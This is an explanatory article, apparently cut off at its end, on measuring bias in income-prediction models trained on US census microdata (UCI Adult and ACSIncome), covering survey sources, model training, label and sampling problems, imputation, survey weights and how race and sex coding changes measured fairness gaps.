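# Bias and fairness in income-prediction models trained on census microdata

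## The census income task and how a model is trained on it

Predicting income from census records is a standard exercise in machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples. Each example is one person's answers to a government survey about matters such as age, schooling, occupation and working hours. A model uses those answers to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The prediction has little practical use, since the survey already records the person's income. Researchers keep returning to the task because the records include each person's sex, race and age, and incomes in the United States differ sharply by all three. This makes the task convenient for testing whether a model makes worse mistakes about some groups than about others, and whether a proposed remedy works.

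The task has two main versions. UCI Adult is a file of 48,842 rows of 1994 data, public since 1996. ACSIncome, from 2021, was meant to replace it and has about 1.66 million rows for the survey year 2018 alone. Both consist of census microdata, which are anonymised survey records that a statistical agency releases, with one row per person. The word "census" is used a little loosely here, because the records come from two sample surveys that the US Census Bureau runs alongside its ten-yearly count of the whole population, not from the count itself.

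### The two surveys

The Current Population Survey (CPS) mainly produces the official monthly unemployment figures. Once a year, interviewers also ask a longer set of questions, the Annual Social and Economic Supplement, from which UCI Adult is drawn. According to the Census Bureau's *Differences Between the American Community Survey (ACS) and the Annual Social and Economic Supplement*, the supplement reaches 100,000 addresses between February and April and covers more than 50 sources of income, all for the previous calendar year. The 1994 records therefore describe what people earned in 1993.

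The American Community Survey (ACS) is far bigger than the CPS. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced ACSIncome, reports that the ACS covers about 3.5 million households a year, against roughly 60,000 a month for the CPS. The law requires people to answer the ACS but not the CPS, and the Census Bureau attributes the ACS's higher response rates, for both whole households and single questions, to this requirement. However, the ACS collects less detail about income, with only eight questions on it. These questions cover the preceding twelve months, and the survey draws a new sample every month, so January and December respondents in the same annual file describe years that barely overlap. According to a Census Bureau comparison of the surveys, the ACS also includes people in prisons and nursing homes, whom the CPS excludes.

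Most users of either survey see only published tables of estimates, but training a model requires individual records. For the ACS, these come from the Public Use Microdata Sample, which contains the answers to every question for a subset of respondents. To protect privacy, the sample identifies locations only by areas with at least 100,000 inhabitants, and the records are altered in other ways.

In 2026 there was a dispute over how the bureau may protect that privacy. In June the Department of Commerce barred "noise infusion", a family of methods that add small random changes to data so that nobody can recover an individual's answers. In August the bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 one-year ACS estimates, which the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed on the order. In December the Census Bureau (2026) was aiming to release the five-year estimates for 2021–2025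 in January 2027. In *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the Georgetown Center for Children and Families raised the possibility that the bureau may end up publishing less about race and ethnicity, which is more worrying for fairness research. The 2018 microdata are already public, so any such loss would affect future versions of ACSIncome.

### One row of each dataset

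Take an invented respondent: a married woman of 38, white, born in the United States, with a bachelor's degree, who works 40 hours a week in sales for a private company. In UCI Adult her row would hold fourteen features:

- her age, the type of employer ("Private") and a survey weight;
- her education, once as a word ("Bachelors") and once as a number;
- marital status, occupation ("Sales") and her relationship to others in the household ("Wife");
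- race and sex;
- capital gains, capital losses, hours worked per week and native country.

The label follows, and records whether the woman's income is more than $50,000. The column named "fnlwgt" is a survey weight, which the Census Bureau calculates so that the sample as a whole matches the population. Unlike the other columns, it doesn't describe the woman herself. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) dropped it in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, as several earlier teams had done.

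ACSIncome has ten features: age, class of worker, schooling, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship to the household's reference person, weekly hours, sex and race. All but age and weekly hours are numeric codes. For example, a married woman with a bachelor's degree who works for a private employer would have a 1 for class of worker, a 21 for schooling, a 1 for marital status and a 2 for sex. ACSIncome omits capital gains and losses, which the earlier UCI Adult dataset included.

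Adult and ACSIncome have nearly identical rules for including a person. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page, that dataset includes people over 16 with adjusted gross income above $100, at least some weekly working hours and a survey weight above 1. For ACSIncome, Ding and colleagues kept the age and hours rules, applied the $100 minimum to total personal income and required a weight of at least 1. Both datasets exclude people who did no work in the past year.

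UCI Adult also has missing values. Le Quy and colleagues counted 3,620 rows with at least one, most often in occupation or type of employer, and 45,222 complete rows. Across all rows, men outnumber women by about two to one (32,650 to 16,192). About a quarter of the people in the complete rows earn more than $50,000. The choice of $50,000 as the income cut-off has a large effect on experimental results.

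### How an accuracy test became a fairness test

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, who worked at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, extracted the records and donated them in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of test datasets. Their reason was not fairness research, and their notes, copied on the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* page, list as a past use Kohavi's 1996 paper on making a simple classifier more accurate by combining it with decision trees.

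In 2009, Toon Calders and two co-authors published the earliest fairness paper on UCI Adult that Ding and colleagues could find. Calders's team chose the dataset partly because it included protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as sex, race or age, on which the law forbids unequal treatment or an auditor checks for it. In 2013, Richard Zemel and colleagues used the dataset in a much-cited paper on "fair representations". Their method rewrites each person's record so that the groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate, while keeping as much of the original information as possible. Fairness software packages such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn later shipped UCI Adult as a standard example. By 2021, more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it.

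In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 fairness articles from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and mid-2021. They found 118 uses of UCI Adult, followed by 81 of the COMPAS data on reoffending. They attributed this to the incentive for researchers to test on the same dataset as a few influential earlier papers. They also considered the prediction task contrived and of little social use. The dataset's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it suits fairness research.

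The exact source of the UCI Adult data went undocumented for 25 years. The repository page lists it only as "1994 Census database", which could mean several products. Ding and colleagues compared the file column by column with more than 400 candidate variables in the 1994 CPS supplement until they had exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns, including the label. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and includes actual incomes, whereas UCI Adult has only a yes-or-no label. They also released folktables, a Python package that downloads ACS microdata and uses it to build ACSIncome and four other prediction tasks for every state and Puerto Rico, for each year from 2014 to 2018.

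Researchers still use UCI Adult alongside its replacement, ACSIncome. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) studied a new kind of neural network, pretrained on many tables, that can label the rows of an unfamiliar table after seeing some labelled examples, without further training. They tested it on 120 tasks from the 2018 ACS, 24 of them versions of ACSIncome, and then on UCI Adult and five other older datasets. Their running example is a bank that predicts whether a client's income will exceed $50,000. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) used only UCI Adult to demonstrate a way of tracing a gap between men and women back to individual features.

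### Training, step by step

Before training a model, researchers set aside some of the data for testing, because a model trained on the test rows could score well by memorising them. For their ACSIncome baselines, Ding and colleagues took at most 100,000 people from each state, randomly assigned 80% of the rows to training and kept the remaining 20% for testing.

The next step is to encode the features as numbers whose sizes are meaningful. Age and hours worked only need rescaling to a common range, but category codes are arbitrary labels. In the ACS, marital status is 1 for a married person and 5 for someone who has never married, so a model that uses these codes as quantities will treat "never married" as five times "married". The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Ding and colleagues did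 this for their reconstruction of UCI Adult. For the ACSIncome baselines they mention only rescaling, which may have hurt the performance of the simpler of their two models.

That simpler model is logistic regression. It multiplies each encoded feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that minimize the total penalty over the training rows. The penalty is −ln(score) for a person who earns more than $50,000 and −ln(1 − score) for anyone else. Confident mistakes therefore receive large penalties. A score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 if the person earns more than $50,000 and 2.30 if not.

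Boosted trees build the score by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions (more than 45 hours a week? a degree?) that ends in a number. The procedure fits one tree, fits a second to correct the remaining errors, and repeats. Boosted trees improve on logistic regression by learning how features combine. For example, a degree may predict high income more strongly at age 45 than at 22. A tree can capture this by placing a question about age before the one about the degree, whereas logistic regression adds the same amount for a degree at every age unless someone adds the combination by hand.

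Either way, the model gives each person a score, which must then be turned into a decision. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues predict high income if the estimated probability is at least *t*, and low income otherwise. This *t* is the decision threshold, and it is very often 0.5. It is easily confused with the income cut-off, which is the dollar amount that defines a high earner. A score of 0.5 does not always mean an even chance of being a high earner. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, for example, gave high earners extra weight in training to make up for their small number, which pushes scores upwards.

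The last step is to compare predictions with labels on the test rows. For ACSIncome in 2018, Ding and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Constant guess ("low income" for everyone) | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression | 77.1% |
| Boosted trees | 79.7% |

Logistic regression reaches 85% accuracy on UCI Adult and 77.1% on ACSIncome, but a constant guess is already right about three times in four on UCI Adult. Logistic regression therefore improves on the constant guess by only about 10 percentage points on UCI Adult, compared with about 14 on ACSIncome.

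### Why no model gets near 100%

Many people with the same age, schooling, occupation and other recorded characteristics earn different amounts. If 70% of the people with one such combination earn more than $50,000, the best a model can do is predict high income for all of them and be wrong about the other 30%. Averaged over all combinations, this unavoidable error is called the irreducible error, or Bayes error. Ding and colleagues consider it "almost certainly far from zero" for their census tasks, in contrast to image recognition, where the picture normally contains the answer and a larger training set can bring the error close to zero. More rows of census data do not help in the same way, because they still lack the information needed to tell apart high and low earners with the same characteristics.

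Irreducible error here means error that no model can remove using only these features. ACSIncome has no column for employer, seniority or state of residence. When Ding and colleagues trained separate boosted trees for each state, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.8%, so knowing the state removes a little of the error. Both figures come from a different set-up than the baselines above. Some of the remaining error is noise in the label, because people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, as Fabris and colleagues point out.

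Nobody knows exactly how low the error can go. Ding and colleagues conjecture that well-tuned tree models are already close to the minimum. The 2026 results fit this conjecture but do not settle it. Across their 120 ACS tasks, with small samples of 3,500 to 12,000 rows, Kenfack and colleagues found an average accuracy of 77.1% for the best pretrained model and 74.4% for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, at its default settings. This is a real improvement, but the accuracy is still far from 100%.

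### Sorting the mistakes

If some mistakes are unavoidable, it matters who bears them, and accuracy cannot tell, because it counts every mistake alike. A confusion table separates them by crossing the true label with the prediction. Here is one with invented numbers, for 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| | High earners predicted high | High earners predicted low | Low earners predicted high | Low earners predicted low |
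|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 280 | 120 | 90 | 510 |
| Women | 150 | 100 | 60 | 690 |

Sex is the protected attribute in this example. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is high income, which is 40% for men (400 of 1,000) and 25% for women (250 of 1,000). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual high earners whom the model predicts to be high earners, which is 70% for men (280 of 400) and 60% for women (150 of 250). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual low earners whom the model predicts to be high earners, which is 15% for men (90 of 600) and 8% for women (60 of 750). Accuracy is higher for women (84%) than for men (79%), even though the model misses a larger share of the high earners among women.

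The income gap in the table, 40% against 25%, comes from the survey answers and does not depend on any model. Evidence that a model discriminates must come from its predictions, for instance from how often it wrongly predicts that women who earn more than $50,000 earn $50,000 or less.

Each rate is also calculated from its own subset of people, which can be much smaller than the dataset. When Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compared true positive rates on UCI Adult, they had 2,862 high-earning men but only 501 high-earning women, so their estimate for women was considerably less certain.

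## Checking the income label and the sample

An audit compares a model's predictions with the label, so any fault in the label affects the fairness results. UCI Adult's yes-or-no label is hard to examine on its own, but Ding and colleagues' reconstruction includes incomes in dollars, which let them test the effect of a different income cut-off.

The rebuilt file does not match UCI Adult exactly. None of the 1994 survey's weight variables exactly matched the "fnlwgt" column, which the original inclusion rules used, so the reconstruction includes slightly more people. Country of birth matched only after the team recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown", and they never found out why this was necessary. Neither problem affects the income label.

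### Moving the income cut-off

Ding's team varied the income cut-off from about $6,000 to about $70,000. At each value they relabelled everyone, trained boosted trees, and measured accuracy and two gaps between groups. The first, the demographic parity gap, is the difference in the share of each group predicted to be high earners. The second is the difference in true positive rates, which is zero when the model satisfies a criterion called equal opportunity.

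Accuracy and both gaps varied substantially with the cut-off. Accuracy changed partly because the cut-off determines how many people fall in each class. The median income in the 1994 data was $26,000, so a model that always predicts "below the cut-off" would be right half the time at that cut-off. It would be right 76% of the time at $50,000, which was the 76th percentile.

The team also tried three standard corrections for the gaps: changing the data before training, constraining the training, and adjusting the decision thresholds afterwards. Removing a gap reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A likely reason is that few people in any group count as high earners at $50,000, so the correction has fewer predictions to change. Testing a method only on the standard label may therefore understate how much accuracy it would lose with a cut-off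 in the middle of the income distribution.

When Ding's team used the method that constrains training to equalise the shares predicted to be high earners, the remaining gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At the highest cut-offs, so few high earners remained that the uncertainty in this gap made the methods hard to compare.

Ding and colleagues concluded that the $50,000 label often understates the wider problem. Users can change the cut-off in folktables, so repeating an ACSIncome audit at several values takes little work.

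### Why accuracy is highest for women and Black people

A standard logistic regression on UCI Adult is right for 85% of people overall, but for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people. This is odd, because models often perform worse for historically disadvantaged groups. The explanation is that $50,000 was the 89th percentile of women's incomes and the 88th percentile of Black people's. Nearly everyone in these groups has the label "low income", which makes the label easy to guess:

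| Group | Share above $50,000 | Accuracy of always guessing "low income" | Accuracy of logistic regression | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24% | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Women | 11% | 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 points |
| Men (implied) | about 30% | about 70% | about 81% | about 11 points |
| Black people | 12% | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points |

The row for men can be calculated from the figures for women and for everyone, because the dataset has about two men for every woman. The model is more accurate for women than for men, but it improves on the constant guess by far less for women.

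The gain in percentage points slightly understates how well the model does for groups where the constant guess is already accurate, since a guess that is right 89% of the time leaves little room for improvement. Another measure is the share of the constant guess's mistakes that the model removes, which is roughly 34% for women, 37% for men and 28% for Black people. By this measure the model does nearly as well for women as for men, and somewhat worse for Black people.

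The paradox would appear even if the model made mistakes at identical rates in both groups. If *b* is a group's base rate, then:

accuracy = *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × (1 − FPR)

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 8% in each of two groups. Its accuracy is then 88.5% in the group with a base rate of 11% and 82.4% in the group with a base rate of 30%. The six-point difference comes entirely from the base rates.

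When Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on the rebuilt 1994 data, the model nevertheless identified a smaller share of Black high earners (46.5%) than of white high earners (58.0%).

### What $50,000 means in a later year

UCI Adult's incomes are for 1993, and ACSIncome's standard version uses the 2018 survey. Between those years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose 74%, from an average of 144.5 to 251.1. Adjusted for this rise, UCI Adult's $50,000 cut-off would be about $87,000 in 2018. Ding and colleagues kept the cut-off at $50,000 so that ACSIncome could replace UCI Adult directly.

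In 1993 money, the ACSIncome cut-off is worth about $28,800, not far above the 1994 survey's median. About 37% of people in ACSIncome are labelled as high earners, compared with 24% in UCI Adult. The newer label is therefore better balanced, but it marks a lower level of real income, so comparisons between the two datasets need care. For example, Ding and colleagues found that the gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in the 1994 data and 14.8 in the 2018 data. Some of that increase may come from the lower real cut-off rather than from any change in society or in the models.

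### Whom the inclusion rules leave out

Both datasets leave out people who did not work in the past year. In *Smallset Timelines*, Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters by comparing the standard rules with a looser set that drops the requirements on income and working hours. They used 2015 ACS data for California, Connecticut and Utah. They argued that people who did not work, or who reported a loss, are still valid cases for prediction.

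In California, the looser rules increase the sample from 187,475 people to 299,619. The standard rules therefore remove 43% of the women over 16 and 32% of the men. With the cut-off held at $36,000, the share of women above it falls from 43.8% under the standard rules to 29.4% under the looser ones. The share falls only because the looser rules add about 65,500 women to the sample, and the two percentages imply that only about 6,600 of them have incomes above $36,000.

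Lucchesi's team then trained logistic regressions under four settings:

- the standard rules with a cut-off of $50,000;
- the standard rules with the state's median as the cut-off ($36,000 in California);
- the looser rules with that same dollar amount;
- the looser rules with their own, lower median ($22,500 in California).

The demographic parity gap between men and women differed significantly across these settings in California, but not in Utah or Connecticut. In Utah, the gap in true positive rates at $50,000 differed significantly from the gap under the other three settings, while in Connecticut it changed much less. Sample size may explain part of this pattern. Under the standard rules, Connecticut has 19,398 rows and Utah 14,868, and the team tested on only a fifth of them, so they could easily have missed a modest change in either state.

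No single rule for whom to include in the sample is correct for every purpose. For instance, retired people and full-time carers also apply for loans, so a sample of workers is a poor basis for conclusions about lending.

Analysts can also apply the work rule by accident. In the ACS, a blank for weekly hours means the person did not work in the past year or was under 16. Deleting incomplete rows, a routine cleaning step, therefore removes everyone who did not work that year. UCI Adult has blanks too, so analysts may want to compare each group's base rate before and after deleting incomplete rows.

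### Misreported incomes

The income label depends on what people told the Census Bureau, often about another member of their household. In *Trouble in the Tails?*, Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues (2019) linked 2006–2011 CPS answers to Social Security Administration earnings records and found that 48% of the earnings reports came from another household member.

Among workers the team could link to administrative records, earnings averaged $47,665 in the survey and $48,478 in the records, in 2010 dollars, a difference of less than 2%. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only earnings, whereas the ACSIncome label uses total income. The administrative records also miss off-the-books pay.

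The average error in reported income can be small even when individual errors are large, because over-reports and under-reports offset each other. An error makes a yes-or-no income label wrong only if it moves the person across the cut-off. With a cut-off of $50,000, a person who earns $52,000 and reports $49,000 gets the wrong label, but one who earns $90,000 and reports $70,000 does not.

Top-coding protects privacy by replacing extremely high incomes with a fixed maximum. The ACS file that Ding and colleagues describe caps total income at $4,209,995 and limits large losses in a similar way. Neither limit can change a label based on a $50,000 threshold, but top-coding could affect an audit that compares groups' average incomes in dollars.

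### Incomes that the Census Bureau fills in

Many people do not answer the income questions. The Census Bureau fills in (imputes) the missing values, so the gaps are not visible in the datasets. *Documentation and Analysis of Item Allocation Rates* (Clark, 2015) describes two methods for the ACS. If a person's other answers determine the missing value, the bureau works it out from them. Otherwise, it uses statistical procedures to take a value from a "donor" who did answer. In the CPS, the donor is someone with similar characteristics.

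Bollinger and colleagues report that 43% of workers in the CPS supplement had imputed earnings by 2015, including people who skipped the earnings questions (25%) and people who refused the whole supplement. They put earnings non-response in the ACS at about 20%. The share of people skipping the CPS earnings questions had more than doubled since the mid-1980s, so UCI Adult probably contains fewer imputed incomes than a recent CPS file.

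Total income in the 2022 ACS missed the Census Bureau's required response rate of 70%, according to the bureau's *Item Allocation Rate for Total Income*, and the bureau published the data under a waiver. This measure exaggerates the problem, because it counts a person's total income as imputed if any of its eight components is, however small. Clark used a more informative measure, the share of a group's income dollars that the bureau imputed. Even so, household income was one of the two items with the highest imputation rates in the 2013 ACS.

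Non-response differs by group. In the data that Bollinger and colleagues studied, Black workers made up 9.9% of those who reported their earnings and 13.0% of those who did not. Given the overall non-response rate of 22.6%, this implies that about 28% of Black workers had imputed earnings, compared with about 22% of white workers. The difference by sex was smaller, with men having the higher rate at about 24%, compared with about 22% for women.

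Non-response also varies with earnings. Bollinger's team could measure this because the administrative records include people who skipped the survey question. Among men, the rate was 27% in the lowest tenth of earners, about 18% in the seventh and eighth tenths, and 32% in the top 1%. The pattern for women was similar but flatter. In those years $50,000 was close to average earnings, in the middle range where non-response varied little, so a label with that cut-off should be less affected by non-response than statistics about very high or very low earners. Consistent with this, the team found that non-response caused little bias in average earnings, but biases of more than 20% in the estimated sex and race gaps at the extremes. In a summary of *Trouble in the Tails?*, Bollinger and Ziliak conclude that the true gaps are wider than those in official statistics.

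Imputation can hide a gap through match bias. A donor resembles the non-respondent only in the characteristics that the bureau uses for matching. The CPS does not match on union membership, so a union member who skips the earnings question usually receives a non-member's earnings, which shrinks the estimated pay advantage of union members. As an extreme case, suppose the true base rates of two groups differ by ten percentage points and the bureau imputes a fifth of the incomes in each group without regard to group membership. The measured difference will then be only eight points.

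The CPS files that Bollinger and colleagues used flag imputed earnings, but UCI Adult and ACSIncome do not. An auditor who goes back to the survey files can calculate results with and without the imputed rows. Deleting those rows does not fully solve the problem, because people who answer the earnings questions differ from those who do not.

### Survey weights

Even if every income were correct, counting each row once would not give figures for the US population, because some rows represent more people than others. A row's survey weight is roughly the number of people that row represents, but ACSIncome uses the weight only to decide which rows to include. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) points out that folktables also ignores the replicate weights, extra sets of weights that the Census Bureau recommends for estimating uncertainty.

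To calculate a weighted true positive rate, an auditor adds up the weights of the high earners the model identifies and divides by the weights of all high earners. Suppose a sample has ten high-earning women. The model identifies six, who each represent 50 people, and misses four, who each represent 150. The unweighted rate is 60%, but the weighted rate is 300 / 900, or 33%. Real weights would rarely make such a large difference, but it's worth checking.

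Most machine-learning studies of survey data skip this step, as Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, a review focused on health research. They illustrated the effect with a model, trained without weights, that predicts diabetes from a national health survey that deliberately over-represents older people and members of minorities. The probability that the model gave a randomly chosen person with diabetes a higher score than one without was 0.782 in the sample and 0.809 after weighting the results to represent the population.

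Weights can also change fairness results. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) studied models that give a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and compared how often the set contained the true answer in different subgroups. Weighting widened the gap between subgroups from 0.115 to 0.135. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), which used ACS data to predict employment, applying the weights changed the measured error rates even though the predictions stayed the same. That study left out 2020, when the ACS microdata had only experimental weights.

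None of these experiments involved an income model, so they don't show how much weights would matter for ACSIncome. Oh and colleagues suggest calculating the results both ways and using the simpler method if the two agree. Unweighted results are also adequate when the goal is only to measure how a model performs on this sample.

### Incomes attached to the wrong people

Auditors can also introduce label errors when they process the data. In *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, Osei (2026) wanted to use actual dollar incomes instead of ACSIncome's yes-or-no label, which required retrieving each person's income and race from the original survey table. The obvious method, looking up the processed table's row numbers in the original table, silently attached the wrong incomes to people.

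This happened because folktables renumbers the rows after filtering. If the filter keeps rows 0, 3 and 4 of the original table, they become rows 0, 1 and 2 of the processed table. Looking up rows 0, 1 and 2 in the original table then gives the right income for the first person and somebody else's for the other two. The software reports no error because all of these row numbers exist in the original table.

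Osei noticed the problem because income had almost no correlation with working hours or education. Both should have a clear positive correlation with income, and they did once Osei took the incomes from folktables' own filtering step. Both states in the study, California and Texas, needed the same fix.

A comparison of average incomes by race could easily have missed this bug. Osei had looked up income and race with the same wrong row numbers, so each income was still paired with the right race, and a racial income gap would have appeared as usual. The other features, such as hours and education, belonged to different people. This problem can arise when someone adds a column from the original file. The standard ACSIncome label does not have it, because folktables filters the label together with the features.

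### A checklist for the label and the sample

Before training a model, an auditor should:

- trace the label to its source and obtain the dollar amounts if they exist;
- calculate each group's base rate and the accuracy of a constant guess;
- choose several cut-offs, including the median, and record which year's dollars they are in;
- count how many people in each group every inclusion rule removes;
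- find the share of imputed incomes in each group, and plan to repeat the audit without them;
- keep the survey weights, so that weighted and unweighted results can be compared;
- after combining any tables, check that income rises with hours and education, and compare a few rows with the original file by hand.

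## Deciding how sex, race and other groups are coded

After fixing the label and the sample, an auditor has to decide which groups to compare. The survey files contain codes for sex and race, but researchers often merge some of these codes or exclude the records of people with certain codes. The size of the measured gap between groups depends on these choices, even when the model's predictions stay the same.

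### The codes in each dataset

UCI Adult has five race codes, and the groups differ greatly in size:

| Race code | Rows | Share labelled high income |
|---|---|---|
| White | 41,762 | 25.4% |
| Black | 4,685 | 12.1% |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1,519 | 26.9% |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 470 | 11.7% |
| Other | 406 | 12.3% |

The "Asian-Pac-Islander" category combines people of Chinese or Indian origin with Native Hawaiians and Samoans. Respondents in 1994 could give only one race, so someone with one Black and one White parent had to choose one race.

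ACSIncome takes its race column from the survey variable RAC1P, for which Ding and colleagues list nine codes:

- 1: White
- 2: Black
- 3: American Indian
- 4: Alaska Native
- 5: a mix of codes 3 and 4, or no tribe given
- 6: Asian
- 7: Pacific Islander, including Native Hawaiian
- 8: any other single race
- 9: more than one race

Codes 1 to 8 are for people who reported only one race, which the Census Bureau labels "White alone", "Asian alone" and so on. Everyone who reported more than one race gets code 9, so someone who reported Black and White has the same code as someone who reported Asian and White, and is left out of any comparison based on code 2 (Black alone). The full ACS files have other variables that mark everyone who reported a given race, alone or in combination, so an auditor can use a wider definition.

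The ACS asks about Hispanic origin in a separate question, and Hispanic people can be of any race. Neither ACSIncome's ten features nor UCI Adult's fourteen include Hispanic origin. In the 2010 census, 26.7 million of the country's 50.5 million Hispanic people gave their race as White alone, so an audit that uses only the race column counts many Hispanic people as White. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) points out that the US government has also classified people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as White. Both datasets record where a person was born, which identifies some immigrants from these groups but none of their American-born children.

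Sex has two codes in both datasets, and neither has a column for gender identity or sexual orientation. As with income, another member of the household often answers for the person, so the recorded race or sex may differ from what the person would have said.

Census files give age in years, but most fairness measures compare groups, so the analyst has to choose where to divide it. US employment law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, which makes 40 a natural dividing line for a hiring audit. A lender might have more reason to look at people aged 62 and over, whom US credit law treats as elderly.

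### Protected attributes that the datasets lack

Simson and colleagues examined 142 fairness papers published between 2014 and mid-2021, which contained 280 experiments on 36 tabular datasets. They compared the columns in these datasets with the characteristics protected by six human rights documents and by US and EU law on lending and hiring. All of these sources protect religion, but none of the datasets records it. Three datasets have information about disability or health, but no experiment used it as a protected attribute. In a smaller check of papers from 2023, they found isolated experiments on disability and sexual orientation, but none on religion.

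Some of these omissions are easy to repair in census data. The ACS includes questions about disability but not religion, and Ding and colleagues included a disability variable in their employment task. An auditor can add the same variable to ACSIncome if each answer stays matched to the right person.

Researchers rarely audit the other attributes already in the file. The summary of US fair lending law that Simson's team used lists age, marital status and national origin among the protected characteristics. ACSIncome includes age and marital status, and place of birth is a rough substitute for national origin.

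Several of the human rights documents forbid discrimination based on property or wealth, but an auditor cannot treat low earners as a protected group in the usual way, because income is what the model predicts. A model that predicted high income equally often for high and low earners would be useless.

### How the coding changes the gap

With more than two groups, a common way to get a single number is to subtract the smallest rate from the largest. For the demographic parity gap this gives:

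gap = (highest share predicted to be high earners in any group) − (lowest such share)

Merging two groups can never increase this gap, because the merged group's rate is an average of the two original rates, weighted by size, and so lies between them. Deleting a group can't increase the gap either. For any model, an auditor who merges or deletes groups will therefore report the same gap or a smaller one.

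UCI Adult makes it possible to compare codings on one fixed population. The differences below are in the true labels, so no model is involved:

| Coding | Rates compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All five codes, largest minus smallest | 26.9% and 11.7% | 15.2 points |
| Three largest groups, largest minus smallest | 26.9% and 12.1% | 14.8 points |
| White against Black only | 25.4% and 12.1% | 13.3 points |
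| White against non-White | 25.4% and 15.3% | 10.1 points |

The comparison of White with non-White people gives the smallest difference because the non-White group includes the "Asian-Pac-Islander" category, whose members are high earners slightly more often than White people. The merged rate of 15.3% describes none of the four groups in it well. The largest-minus-smallest difference is also limited, because it does not show which groups have the highest and lowest rates. Here, White people do not have the highest rate, though a reader might assume they do. Publishing every group's rate next to the difference solves this.

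Hispanic origin can matter even more. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) used the 2018 ACSIncome data for California, with 195,665 people in five groups: White (42.5%), Hispanic (33.1%), Asian (16.6%), Black (4.2%) and other (3.6%). These shares add up to 100%, so each Hispanic person counts only as Hispanic. Boosted trees that did not use race as an input had a demographic parity gap of 35.3 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. Adding race as an input raised the gap to 40.5 points, while accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

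To see how much of such a gap depends on the groups, take the real California shares and some invented prediction rates. Suppose the model predicts high income for 54% of White people, 52% of Asian people, 42% of the "other" group, 37% of Black people and 19% of Hispanic people. Now suppose the auditor has only the race column, in which half of the Hispanic people appear as White and half as "other". The White rate falls to 44%, because the White group now includes many people with a rate of 19%, and the "other" rate falls to 23%. The same predictions then give six different gaps:

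| Comparison | Hispanic people as a separate group | Race column only |
|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | 35 points | 29 points |
| White against everyone else | 23 points | 8 points |
| White against Black only | 17 points | 7 points |

Keeping only the four largest groups would not change the 35-point gap, because the "other" group's rate is neither the highest nor the lowest. However, the audit would then exclude about 7,000 Californians, and readers could not tell this from the headline figure.

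Published gaps are therefore hard to compare across studies. Kher and colleagues also tested boosted trees on UCI Adult and found a gap of 9.5 points between White and non-White people. Ding and colleagues subtracted the Black rate from the White rate and found a gap of 17.7 points for the whole country in 2018. The three results differ in population and grouping, and the UCI Adult result also differs in year and in the real value of the income cut-off, so they do not show that the California model is the least fair.

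### How often researchers merge or drop groups

Simson and colleagues counted how often papers deleted or merged racial groups in one dataset, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Like UCI Adult, COMPAS has a few large racial groups and some very small ones, though it is not a census dataset. Of 69 papers that used it, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they had handled race. Of those 59, 38 deleted some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six categories. In 53 papers, only two groups remained. Only the paper that kept all six categories had Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

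Some research on census data still reduces protected attributes to two values. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, defines the protected attribute as having exactly two values for both UCI Adult and ACS income data. Kher's team used five groups for California but reduced UCI Adult's five race codes to two.

Coding can also affect which model looks fairest. Simson's team looked at nine papers that used a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing records and found seven combinations of file version, protected attribute and coding. The papers coded age in three ways, one of which put people aged 25 to 59 in one group and everyone else in the other. The team trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings). Rankings by the gap in true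 positive rates between groups had an average correlation of only 0.04.

This result arose partly because some combinations protected age and others protected job or marital status, and a model with a small gap by age need not have a small gap by marital status. The experiment does not isolate the effect of coding a single attribute in different ways, but it does show that calling a model the fairest on a dataset means little unless the groups are specified.

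### When merging is reasonable

The best argument for merging small groups is sample size. If an auditor sets aside a fifth of UCI Adult for testing, about 94 people in the test data will be coded "Amer-Indian-Eskimo", and about 11 of them will be high earners. Misclassifying one more of those high earners lowers the group's true positive rate by about nine percentage points.

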